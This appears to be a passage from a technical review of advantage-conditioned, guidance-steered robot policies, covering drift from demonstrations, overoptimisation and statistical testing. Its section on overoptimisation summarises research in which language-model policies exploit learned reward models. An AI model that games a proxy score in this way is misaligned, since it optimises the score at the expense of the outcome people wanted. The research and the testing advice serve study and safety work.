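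Sharing one Q-function may also have put DDPG and FQL at a disadvantage. Both normally train a Q-function together with the policy, so that it learns about the actions the policy currently prefers. The shared Q-function instead came from implicit Q-learning, which trains it without a policy. The benchmark therefore compares ways of using a given Q-function. Frans and colleagues do not claim that CFGRL is a state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning method by itself.

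The practical benefit of CFGRL is that it needs fewer training runs. With four runs per setting, searching over four values of β took 16 AWR runs per task, and searching over five FQL settings took 20. CFGRL needed four, because each trained network could run at all five guidance weights. This saving would matter much more for a VLA. If one fine-tuning run takes 200 hours on an H100, trying four values of β takes 800 hours. RECAP gives up much of the saving by adjusting the threshold instead of the guidance weight.

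### Tests by other groups

*RePO-VLA* takes its reproduction of RECAP from the open-source training software RLinf. The paper's own method gives the policy a progress value between 0 and 1, and sets that value to 1 when the policy runs. Both methods started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and had the same data budget and number of training steps. The operator did not know which policy was running. In half of the attempts, a person disturbed the robot once, for example by moving an object or making it slip.

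| Task (10 attempts per result) | π0.5 | RECAP, N = 50 | RECAP, N = 100 | Progress value, same budget as N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 30% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Folding a towel | 40% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Pouring water, disturbed | 20% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Folding a towel, disturbed | 20% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

With the larger budget, both methods succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with 11 for the starting model. That improvement is nearly four standard errors, so the recipe can clearly help on another group's robot. The experiment tested only offline training on a fixed budget, without RECAP's repeated rounds. It also did not include a policy trained on the same RECAP data without labels, so the improvement may come partly from the additional data. The tie is consistent with the paper's caution against ranking the two methods.

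A separate towel-folding experiment isolates the effect of conditioning, but it conditions on the progress value instead of RECAP's label. Every policy in this table except the first used the full dataset, which had four times the original amount of recovery data.

| Training method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Imitation of all the data | 20% | 20% |
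| Imitation weighted by estimated progress | 50% | 20% |
| All the data, with the progress value as input | 70% | 70% |

Adding the value raised successes from 4 to 14 in 20 attempts. The data, starting model and training budget were the same, so this is strong evidence that a policy can benefit from labels that show which recorded behaviour was good. Weighted imitation, which resembles AWR, succeeded 7 times in 20, but it used a different model to estimate progress. Its weaker result may be due to those estimates, which sometimes rose after a physical failure.

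Filtered imitation did slightly better than advantage conditioning when data were scarce, though the difference could be chance. *RePO-VLA* compares its conditioned policy with a filtered policy from an earlier stage of training, which imitates demonstrations and the corrective part of each recovery but leaves out the mistakes. With only 50 recovery episodes per task, the filtered policy succeeded in 32 of 80 attempts across four tasks and the conditioned policy in 28, so including the mistakes brought no visible benefit. With four times as much recovery data, the conditioned policy did far better than the filtered one on two tasks. But the filtered policy's scores came from the smaller dataset, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data.

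Kong and colleagues tested Evo-RL, an open-source framework they describe as iterative offline RL, the same broad family as RECAP. They collected only 20 attempts per task in each round, with human corrections. After two rounds of clothes folding, Evo-RL succeeded in 18 of 20 test attempts, compared with 15 for π0.5. On table wiping, one round raised the score from 14 to 18. Using their movement-style tokens during data collection raised both scores to 19. One more success in 20 is not a meaningful difference, but the gains without the tokens suggest that even a little practice can help.

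A simulated experiment in the same paper gives a better reason to vary the robot's behaviour. Kong and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts per update and trained on only the 512 most diverse. The resulting policy matched one trained on all 1,024 and did much better than one trained on 512 attempts that weren't selected for diversity. More varied data could therefore help as much as a different extraction method.

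On the chess-playing robot and in *UR-VC*'s garment folding, by contrast, advantage conditioning showed no clear gain over plain imitation.

### Which method fits

Once a dataset has advantage labels, filtered imitation is the easiest method to try, because it needs only the positive recordings and the existing training code. It is also the most informative baseline for advantage conditioning. If both use the same threshold and the conditioned policy does no better at *w* = 1, either the negative recordings add little or the network is not using the label well.

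| Method | Conditions that favour it | Main reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage conditioning | A large flow-matching VLA, plenty of good and bad recordings, and expensive retraining | The network may ignore the label |
| Filtered imitation | Few useful failures, or enough good recordings to train on alone | It learns nothing from the recordings it discards |
| AWR | Advantages that differ greatly in size, with a Q-function that averages out luck | A few recordings can dominate training |
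| PPO and related methods | A fast simulator and usable action likelihoods | It needs many fresh attempts |
| Add-on to a frozen VLA | A policy that is nearly right and needs small, precise corrections | It cannot easily produce a new technique |

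## How far the policy can move from the demonstrations

A policy can depart from its demonstrations in four ways. It can use recorded actions in new proportions, produce actions that nobody recorded, reach new situations, or learn from a reference policy that itself changes. Imitation training pulls the policy towards the recorded behaviour. This pull, which researchers often call the imitation prior, limits some departures much more effectively than others.

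### Four kinds of departure

Reweighting is the mildest change to the policy. With it, the robot grips the shirt by the hem 42 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, but every grip it uses is in the recordings. At *w* = 1, no single decision can change by more than −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the share of positive labels.

Guidance can also produce actions outside the recordings. At weights above 1, for example, it can make the robot pull a sleeve faster than anyone did in the data. In theory, an action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability at any weight, but a trained network never learns an exact zero.

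A policy can reach situations that the demonstrations don't cover even if each of its actions appears in them. Suppose the operators sometimes flung a sleeve across quickly and waited for the cloth to settle, and at other times laid it down gently and started the next fold at once. A policy that favours quick actions may fling the sleeve and start the next fold while the cloth is still swinging, which the operators never did.

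The reference policy also changes between rounds. Amin and colleagues describe the reference in RECAP as a mixture of human behaviour and previously deployed policies. Once half of the data is fast folds, a policy can stay close to the reference and still be far from the original demonstrations.

| Departure | How well the imitation prior limits it |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions in new proportions | Well at *w* = 1, and less as *w* rises |
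| Actions outside the recordings | Well at *w* = 1 if the network is accurate, poorly at high weights |
| New situations | Hardly at all, because it limits each action but not where a sequence of actions leads |
| A moving reference | Only relative to the current data |

The prior is also a much less useful reference in a new situation. Without a label, the network will still output an action chunk for the swinging cloth, but that chunk is extrapolated from other situations. A policy could match it exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still ruin the fold.

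### Small changes over a whole episode

KL divergences add up over an episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and of the physical responses to them. The responses follow the same physics under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. Writing τ for the episode,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

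Suppose the robot makes one decision a second, and 40 per cent of the actions in every situation have a positive label. The policy can then move up to 0.92 nats from the demonstrations at each decision, and up to about 184 nats over a 200-second episode.

If the operators took a quick option 40 per cent of the time at every decision, a policy that always took it would reach this limit. None of its choices would look strange to an operator, but the operators would make 200 quick choices in a row only about once in 10⁸⁰ attempts.

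Choosing among whole episodes moves a policy much less than advantage labels can, because it makes only one choice, while advantage labels allow a choice at every step. If the robot folded a shirt 300 times and kept only the best fold, that fold would come from a distribution at most ln 300 ≈ 5.7 nats from the reference. To reach 184 nats this way, the robot would have to choose the best of about 10⁸⁰ episodes. The per-step choices that allow the large distance also let RECAP combine the good parts of different attempts, which is one of its main strengths.

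Real policies should stay well below 184 nats. In the earlier three-grip example, conditioning moved the policy by 0.18 nats, although the bound allowed 0.84. At that rate, 200 decisions would add up to 36 nats. Many moments in a fold also offer no real choice, so they add almost nothing to the total.

The accumulated distance matters because the improvement theorem requires a non-negative average advantage in the situations that the new policy visits. Frans and colleagues explain that practical methods use the situations in the reference policy's data instead. Earlier work shows that this substitution still supports steady improvement if the divergence between the two policies is bounded. A bound that permits 184 nats per episode gives little assurance of improvement, because the two policies could spend most of the episode in different situations.

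### When the reference moves

How fast the reference moves depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose an action makes up 1 per cent of the demonstrated actions in a given situation and always gets a positive label. If 40 per cent of the actions in that situation are positive in every round, plain conditioning multiplies the action's share of the data by 2.5 each time.

| Policy after | Training only on the latest attempts | Keeping all earlier data |
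|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Round 2 | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Round 3 | 15.6% | 6.6% |
| Round 4 | 39.1% | 9.0% |

The last column assumes that each round adds as many examples as there were demonstrations. RECAP keeps all its data, so its reference should move at roughly the slower pace. Restarting each round from the pre-trained checkpoint does not slow the reference further.

RECAP's threshold does not bring this process to an end, because the researchers choose it so that a set share of the attempts counts as positive, however good the attempts have become. Once nearly every fold is fast and correct, the top 40 per cent will include many that were only lucky. It may also include folds that saved half a second in a way the reward does not penalise, such as pulling harder on the seams.

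Further rounds also correct mistakes. If a harder pull tears a shirt and an annotator marks the attempt as a failure, the next value function will learn from that outcome. A fixed set of demonstrations offers no such correction. But an annotator would probably miss strained seams, so the pulls that cause them could keep getting positive labels.

### A harmful action with the wrong label

The imitation prior should offer some protection when the value function is wrong, because a harmful action that operators rarely took starts with a low probability. Suppose a sleeve snags on the edge of the table. The reference policy yanks it free 1 per cent of the time, which damages the cloth, but the value function wrongly gives the yank a 99 per cent chance of a positive label. Lifting the sleeve carefully has a reference probability of 20 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of a positive label. The other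 79 per cent of actions are mediocre, and 30 per cent of them get a positive label.

Exact tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by the label's chance to the power *w*, gives these policies:

| Guidance weight *w* | Yank | Careful lift | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 42.2% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 88.5% | 0.0% |
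| 31 | 49.0% | 51.0% | 0.0% |

The yank overtakes the careful lift when 0.01 × 0.99ʷ exceeds 0.2 × 0.9ʷ, which happens at

$$w = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.1} \approx 31$$

The yank starts out 20 times rarer than the lift, and each extra unit of *w* raises its odds relative to the lift by only 10 per cent. RECAP uses weights of at most about 2.5, so on this measure the prior keeps the yank much rarer than the lift.

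However, overtaking is a lenient test. At *w* = 3, the weight Frans and colleagues used in their goal-conditioned experiments, the robot yanks about one snagged sleeve in 18, while the reference policy yanks one in 100. The robot also handles snags much better overall, so its success rate could rise while the damage increases.

With a larger labelling error, the yank would overtake the careful lift at a much lower *w*. If the careful lift had only a 50 per cent chance of a positive label, perhaps because it is slow, this would happen at *w* = 4.4.

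Errors in the policy network could have the same effect. Guidance depends on the ratio between the predictions with and without the label, and the network has few examples of a rare action from which to learn that ratio. Suppose the network correctly predicts how often the yank occurs among positive actions but, without the label, gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent instead of the correct 1 per cent. This error doubles the ratio for the yank, and guidance raises that factor of two to the power *w*. With the original label chances, the crossing point falls from 31 to 4.7.

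These figures all assume exact tilting, which guided sampling only approximates. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for two separate policies combined with the same formula. In the sleeve-pulling example from the section on sampling, the approximation error at *w* = 4 took the policy as far from the reference as exact tilting would at a weight of about 48. The snagged sleeve is a different problem, so the yank would not necessarily win at *w* = 4, but the figure of 31 does not rule it out.

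A strict threshold can cause a similar problem even without guidance. If only 10 per cent of the actions after a snag were labelled positive, and a yank still had a 99 per cent chance of being labelled positive, plain conditioning would make the robot yank 9.9 per cent of snagged sleeves.

### Using guidance to leave the data on purpose

PrefPI, the preference method from Rho and colleagues, uses guidance to reach behaviour outside the starting policy's effective support, which they define as the set of trajectories whose probability density is above a small threshold. "Outside the data" therefore means extremely unlikely under the starting policy, not strictly impossible.

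In each round, the user picks from 30 to 50 attempts. In the main simulated experiments, the top 40 per cent of the successful attempts joined a set of preferred examples, which held only the latest 40. The network learned to imitate this set when its instruction began with a special marker, and to imitate all of the successful attempts so far when it did not. The next policy combined the two predictions with a weight of *w* = 5, twice the highest that Amin and colleagues suggest.

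Guidance can take the robot past its best attempts, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the robot has carried a cube at an average height of 13 centimetres, and the preferred attempts average 14.5 with the same spread. Guidance at *w* = 5 then sets the target height to 13 + 5 × 1.5 = 20.5 centimetres. If the network can still grasp and place the cube at that height, some of the new attempts will succeed and join the data, and the next round builds on them.

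Rho and colleagues tested this with the π0.5 VLA in simulation and on a real robot arm, which had to place a cube on a plate. The original model never succeeded at the real-arm task, so they first trained it on 100 demonstrations.

| Setting | What the user preferred | Result | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Finishing sooner (three tasks) | About 25–38% faster | 400 |
| Simulation | Lifting a bowl higher | 65% higher | 320 |
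| Simulation | Pushing a plate further one way | 106% further | 200 |
| Real arm | Finishing sooner | From 19.8 to 10.8 seconds | 150 |
| Real arm | Carrying the cube higher | From 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres | 150 |
| Real arm | Throwing the cube further | About 4.5 times as far | 30 per round |

On the real arm, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent in most rounds. In simulation, it usually stayed above 90 per cent during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Steering beyond that point lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 per cent. The paper's introduction reports larger changes in simulation, where the bowl rose from about 15 to 37 centimetres, an increase of almost 150 per cent. That figure may come from a longer run, but the paper doesn't explain why it differs from the 65 per cent.

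Comparisons on simpler simulated tasks suggest that guidance was essential. Filtered imitation, which also trained on the preferred attempts in every round but used no guidance, hardly changed the robot's behaviour. One reason is that repeated selection reduces variety. Keeping the top 40 per cent of a normal distribution raises its average by 0.97 standard deviations but shrinks its standard deviation to 56 per cent of the original. The next round gains only 0.54 of the original standard deviation, and the one after that 0.30. Without a new source of variety, the total gain cannot exceed about 2.2 of the original standard deviations. But when the desired behaviour was already common and the goal was to succeed more often, filtered imitation did as well as PrefPI or slightly better.

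Guidance sometimes sharply reduced the success rate. On a task that rewarded a wide detour on the way to an object, PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30 per cent. The starting policy's detours barely varied on this task, averaging 1.90 centimetres over 250 attempts with a standard deviation of only 0.022 centimetres.

Rho and colleagues tested the effect of variety in the demonstrations. They trained two starting policies on 100 synthetic demonstrations each, with bowl heights between 12.5 and 17.5 centimetres for one policy and between 14 and 16 for the other. After training with PrefPI, the policy that started from the wider range reached a bowl height of about 24 centimetres with more than 85 per cent success. The other policy reached only about 20 centimetres, and its success rate dropped to about 50 per cent.

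Both policies moved well outside the range of their demonstrations. The policy trained on varied demonstrations ended 9 centimetres above its starting average of 15, which is 3.6 times the 2.5 centimetres its demonstrations covered on either side. The policy trained on narrow demonstrations ended 5 centimetres above its starting average, or 5 times its range of 1 centimetre. This second policy, which was less reliable, therefore moved less in centimetres but further relative to its data. Narrow demonstrations are not necessarily a safer starting point, because they give the policy less experience to draw on once guidance pushes it outside their range.

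PrefPI relies on both guidance and a moving reference. Each round continues training the previous round's network, whereas RECAP restarts each round. The VLA experiments all used *w* = 5, so they don't show how far the policy would have moved with a lower weight. They show that an imitation loss on a robot's own attempts can nearly double the height of a motion within 150 attempts.

### Other signs of policies leaving their data

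Zhou and Levine's simulated experiments show that a policy is easier to push outside its training data once it responds properly to its advantage input. In policies that responded little to this input, changing the requested advantage altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random starting noise, and requesting a higher advantage did not affect their performance.

To make the network more responsive, Zhou and Levine then trained it to learn a correction to the unlabelled prediction, and added several generated actions, with estimated advantages, for every recorded state. When they requested a very high advantage from the retrained network without guidance, performance dropped sharply on all six tasks with data designed to resemble human demonstrations. It also dropped sharply on the longest puzzle in the other benchmark, whose data came from scripted behaviour with random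 goals. The decline was milder on that benchmark's remaining tasks. Zhou and Levine attribute the drops to narrow data, in which such high advantages probably never occur.

RECAP's advantage label has only two values, so an operator can't request an advantage beyond those in the data. The operator can push the policy too far only by raising the guidance weight *w*. Zhou and Levine found that too high a weight usually hurt performance with their own form of guidance as well.

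Park and colleagues say that guidance on a VLA's instruction is often unstable because slightly different wording can lead to very different actions. An advantage label at least keeps the same wording every time.

Moving away from the demonstrations can also help. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the gradient of a Q-function to steer an ordinary imitation policy as it denoises an action. This requires estimating the final action from a noisy one. A rough one-step estimate worked better than running the whole denoising process, and they think this is because it ties the action less closely to the dataset.

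The source of the guidance also matters in this method. In a one-dimensional example with three groups of recorded actions, following the Q-function's slope at the noisy actions led to a poor final action at every weight tested. The Q-function had been trained only on finished actions, so its slope at noisy ones was unreliable.

The published real-robot results for RECAP cover success and speed, but not how far the motion moved from the demonstrations as *w* increased.

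### What research on overoptimisation adds

Overoptimisation means pushing a learned score so high that the thing it stands for gets worse. The best-known measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimised a language model against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When they chose the best of *N* answers, the large model's score followed

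$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

which peaks at *d* = α/2β. Here α measures how useful the first steps away from the reference are, and β how quickly errors in the small model cancel the gain. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement in the large model's score at a given distance. The penalty controlled how far the model moved, but it did not make the movement any more useful.

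*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proved that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose an action has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model overrates it by a million points. A policy that takes it once in a thousand decisions gains about 1,000 points while moving only 0.006 nats from the reference, but its behaviour is no better. The existing language reward models the researchers tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is a risk with other possible rewards and may not affect those in use.

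Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed limiting how far a policy changes the situations it visits, rather than its actions. This worked better in their experiments, and it also addresses the case of the swinging cloth, where each action is ordinary and only the situation is new.

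Robot performance probably also rises and then falls as *w* increases. CFGRL's success rates did so on some simulated tasks. Its goal-conditioned tests had no learned value function to exploit, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

The heavy-tailed failure mostly does not occur with a two-valued label. However much the value function overrates an action, that action can at most receive a positive label every time. With exact tilting at weight *w* ≥ 1, the action becomes at most 1/*p*ʷ times as likely. For *p* = 0.4, this limit is 2.5 times at *w* = 1 and 98 times at *w* = 5. AWR's exponential weights have no such limit unless users add one, as Zhou and Levine do by capping the weights at 100.

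Distances in nats do not carry over from one task to another, because a nat has no fixed physical size. If a motion is normally distributed and its average shifts by *k* standard deviations while its spread stays the same, the KL divergence is *k*²/2 nats. On Rho and colleagues' real arm, the cube's height had a standard deviation of about 2.9 centimetres, or 27 per cent of its average, so a rise of 9.1 centimetres would be about 4.9 nats. On the detour task, where the standard deviation was 0.022 centimetres, a shift of one millimetre would be about 10 nats. A KL limit copied from one task to another could therefore rule out a harmless change or allow a large one.

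Some robot results are also easy to check, such as whether a shirt is on the stack, while a language model's reward lacks such a check. When Rho and colleagues gave two competing methods a learned reward, they retrained it on fresh evidence in every round, because a reward model trained only on the first policy's attempts might score new behaviour incorrectly.

Another of their comparisons, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows a different way to overoptimise. DPO trains a policy to fit preferred attempts better and rejected ones worse. In their experiments, the loss could fall because the policy got worse at reproducing the rejected attempts, without getting better at the preferred ones. They had to cap this part of the loss to keep training stable. Advantage conditioning avoids this problem during training because it imitates bad actions under their own label. It pushes the policy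 away from other behaviour only when the robot runs with *w* above 1.

### Is the imitation prior a safeguard?

One view is that advantage conditioning is a restrained form of reinforcement learning. Methods that follow a Q-function's gradient tend to push the policy toward actions the Q-function overrates, whereas RECAP's value function only scores recorded behavior. An overestimate can therefore do harm only if a person or robot has already done something like the overrated action. Unlike a gradient, the positive recordings can be watched, so reviewers can sample them to see what the policy is learning to copy.

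This argument is strongest for a single round at *w* = 1. It weakens over repeated rounds because the policy's own unusual actions enter the data and receive labels. The value function may overrate any of these new actions, although each one also adds a real outcome that may correct the error.

The opposing view is that the freedom to change the guidance weight *w* after training, which Frans and colleagues present as a benefit, also lets an operator increase the optimisation without producing a new model. Suppose a company tests a laundry robot at *w* = 1, and a busy site later raises the weight to 2.5 to fold faster. The network file is identical, so the change would not trigger a review process that starts only when the network changes. In the snagged-sleeve example, the share of yanks would rise from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, even with exact sampling.

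Software may be able to make this change without a person. During training, Ding and colleagues' software adjusts the weight it uses to blend two policies. It aims to raise the estimated value of the robot's actions while keeping a minimum distance from the purely reward-seeking policy. The weight stays between 0 and 1, so the software never extrapolates beyond the two policies. A similar controller that allowed weights above 1 could change how strongly a working robot optimises from one hour to the next.

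A high weight often makes the robot move roughly or fail, which alerts people to the problem. That is some protection in a simulator, but a real robot may break something before anyone notices. The success rate can also stay high when the robot's behaviour changes a lot. PrefPI's real arm threw a cube several times as far as before and still succeeded in over 90 per cent of its attempts in most rounds. The user wanted it to throw the cube, but an unwanted change would be hard to spot from the success rate if the robot still succeeded that often.

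At *w* = 1, the prior limits each decision, and a two-valued label limits the effect of a learned value function's worst errors. But these limits depend on the particular dataset, threshold and weight, and someone with access to the robot's settings can remove part of them in seconds by raising *w*. Amin and colleagues usually increase optimisation through the threshold instead, which requires new labels and a training run, both of which leave a record.

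A developer could make the weight harder to change by never dropping the label during training, which would leave the network with no unlabelled prediction to guide away from. But the robot could then no longer return to the reference policy at *w* = 0, and a determined user could still push the positive prediction away from the negative one.

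## Testing an advantage-conditioned policy before use

An advantage-conditioned policy needs two tests that a plain imitation policy does not. One checks whether the label changes the robot's behaviour, and the other finds how high the guidance weight *w* can safely be set. Both need a written definition of success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated above the table, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the criteria beforehand and that someone else apply them, which makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

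### Testing the label

The first step is to run the same task with a positive label, a negative label and no label, keeping the network and starting positions the same and setting *w* = 1 for the labelled runs. The positive label should give the best results and the negative label the worst, with the unlabelled policy usually in between. If all three behave alike, the network has probably not learned to use the label, and raising *w* will not help.

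Developers can check whether the policy responds to its advantage label without running a robot. For each of a few hundred recorded observations held out from training, they can generate one action chunk per label from the same starting noise. If the sampler adds no further noise, any difference between the chunks comes from the label. This difference should be clearly visible compared with the difference that changing the starting noise makes.

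Running the policy on the robot then shows whether the label affects task performance. For a policy that is reliable but slow, completion time is a better measure than success rate. If completion times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 35 attempts per label are usually enough to detect a 10-second difference. Detecting a rise in success rate from 80 to 90 per cent takes about 200 attempts per label.

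Conditioning the policy on the negative label prompts it to imitate the worst recordings in its training data, which may include spilled coffee and crushed boxes. Tests with this label should use cheap objects and a low speed limit, with nobody within reach of the arms.

### Raising the guidance weight

The label test has already covered *w* = 0 (label absent) and *w* = 1 (label positive). Testers can then raise the weight in steps of 0.25 up to 2.5, the top of the range that Amin and colleagues suggest. At each of the six new weights, they should record success, completion time, force or acceleration, and distance from the logged actions.

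A tester can measure how far the policy's action chunks are from the training data by comparing each one with the closest chunk recorded in a similar situation. Measuring recordings held back from training in the same way shows what distances are normal. Suppose 5 per cent of the held-back chunks exceed some cut-off distance. If 6 per cent of the policy's chunks exceed it at a weight of *w* = 1 and 20 per cent at *w* = 2, the higher weight often produces motions unlike any in the data.

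Acceleration can be calculated from the joint positions, but the calculation magnifies noise. At 50 readings a second, it divides small differences in position by 0.02² = 0.0004, so random errors of 0.001 radians in the readings become errors of about 6 radians per second squared. The positions therefore need smoothing, which must be the same at every weight. Force can be measured with a sensor at the wrist or estimated from the motor currents.

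The stopping rule has to exist before the first attempt, or a tester who likes the faster motion will be tempted to excuse one dropped cup. For example, the rule could end the sweep and return to the previous weight if any of these happens:

- an attempt damages something or exceeds the force limit;
- more than 10 per cent of chunks lie beyond the distance cut-off;
- five or more of ten attempts fail.

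The last condition is loose because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will fail at least three attempts in ten about 7 per cent of the time. Stopping at three failures would therefore end a six-step sweep about 35 per cent of the time, even if the success rate stayed at 90 per cent throughout. Stopping at five reduces this to 1 per cent, but catches a drop to 70 per cent success only about one time in seven. Force and distance are better early warnings because every attempt supplies many measurements.

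Raising the weight *w* in steps is safer than testing values in random order, but it mixes the weight's effect with that of anything else that changes during the day. By *w* = 2.5, the gripper pads may have worn and the operator may be tired. The sweep should therefore only rule out weights, and a second round can compare the remaining ones in random order.

The weight that scores best in that round then needs fresh attempts, because its score will be partly luck. If all six weights have a true success rate of 85 per cent and each is tested 30 times, the best score will average about 93 per cent.

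### After every retraining

Both tests must be repeated for each new network, because the same weight has a different effect. If positive sleeve pulls are half a standard deviation faster than the average pull, with the same spread, guidance at *w* = 2 moves the average by one standard deviation, or 0.5 nats. If new labels make the positive pulls a full standard deviation faster than average, the same weight moves it by two standard deviations, or 2 nats. An approval should therefore name both the network and the weight.

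It also helps to rerun the old policy alongside the new one. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If the researchers had first tested a newly trained policy that day, they could easily have blamed the training for its failures.

### Throughput against success rate

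A less reliable policy can have higher throughput. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a policy that succeeds on 85 per cent of 80-second attempts completes about 38 shirts an hour (3,600 × 0.85/80), while one that succeeds on 95 per cent of 100-second attempts completes about 34. But the faster policy fails about seven times an hour, compared with about twice for the slower one.

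Clearing up after a failure takes time too. If each failure stops the robot for *c* seconds, the two policies complete the same number of shirts when

$$\frac{0.85}{80+0.15c} = \frac{0.95}{100+0.05c}$$

which gives *c* = 90. A laundry that needs two minutes to untangle a failed shirt therefore gets more done with the slower policy, even before counting any damage.

The success rate depends on the time limit. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, found that robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. When the researchers cut the real attempts off at the simulation's time limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulation's. A higher *w* could raise the success rate just by helping the robot finish more attempts before time runs out. Repeating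 some attempts with a longer limit would show whether the robot also makes fewer mistakes.

Policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and six of its seven failures were bad grasps or drops. The second succeeded in 14 of 20 and picked up the bar every time, but in its failures it missed the tray or moved away from it. Answering a list of yes-or-no questions about each attempt, including whether the robot hit anything, would reveal any similar change in failures as *w* rises.

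### How many attempts are enough

If a policy succeeds in 27 of 30 attempts, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is about 74 to 97 per cent. The next table shows how many attempts are needed to tell two policies apart, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

| True success rates | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|
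| 90% and 60% | 32 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 690 |

Robotics papers rarely run this many attempts. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), studies of dexterous manipulation typically report 10 to 20 real attempts per condition, without intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning from the Toyota study that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

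Comparing two confidence intervals by eye can also miss a difference that a direct test would detect. The intervals for 90 and 78 successes in 100 attempts each overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Measuring how often rare damage happens takes even more attempts. If the robot tears nothing in 30 folds, it could still be tearing almost one shirt in ten. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 folds without a tear.

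Stopping early can save robot time, but only with a test built for it. Someone who checks an ordinary 5 per cent test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate to about 19 per cent. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer an alternative in which the tester fixes the error rate and the maximum number of attempts beforehand. An evidence score *X* starts at 1, and each pair of attempts changes it:

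$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\mathrm{new}}-r_{\mathrm{old}})\bigr)$$

Here *r* is each policy's progress on the task, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before each pair. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair multiplies the score by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds and halves it if only the other policy does. For a 5 per cent error rate, the test ends when the score reaches 20, which takes the new policy eight wins without a loss. If the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the tester checks the score.

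Testers also need fewer attempts to tell policies apart when they score progress instead of only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five long tasks from the Toyota study, which had used 500 real attempts. Early stopping reduced this to 376 attempts with success or failure alone, and to 286 with partial credit for completed steps. On the apple-slicing task, 50 attempts per policy were too few to distinguish the success rates, but 29 were enough with partial credit. A policy that completes more steps does not necessarily finish the task more often, so testers should report both measures.

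Jobs in a long continuous run provide less evidence than the same number of independent jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, notes that each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so it recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence. If a robot folds 20 shirts in each of ten runs, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 folds provide as much evidence as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42, independent folds.

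### Blind trials and independent judges

The Toyota researchers grouped their real-world attempts by starting position, running each policy once from a position, in random order, before moving to the next. The evaluator did not know which policy was running and used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in place. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses a similar procedure and explains that mixing the runs spreads changes in lighting, wear and attention about equally across policies. Blinding is harder when comparing guidance weights because a high weight may make the robot visibly faster. In that case, a second person can judge success from a photograph of the finished shirt.

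Matched starting positions also allow a sharper comparison with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the positions where the outcomes differ. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) applies the test to the same simulated tasks with and without a change in the scene, but it works equally well for comparing two guidance weights. If the outcomes differ at ten positions and one weight succeeds at nine of them, the p-value is 0.02. If it succeeds at eight, the p-value is 0.11. *LIBERO-MAX* cautions that its intervals do not cover differences between training runs, so a good result for one network may not hold for another from a new run.

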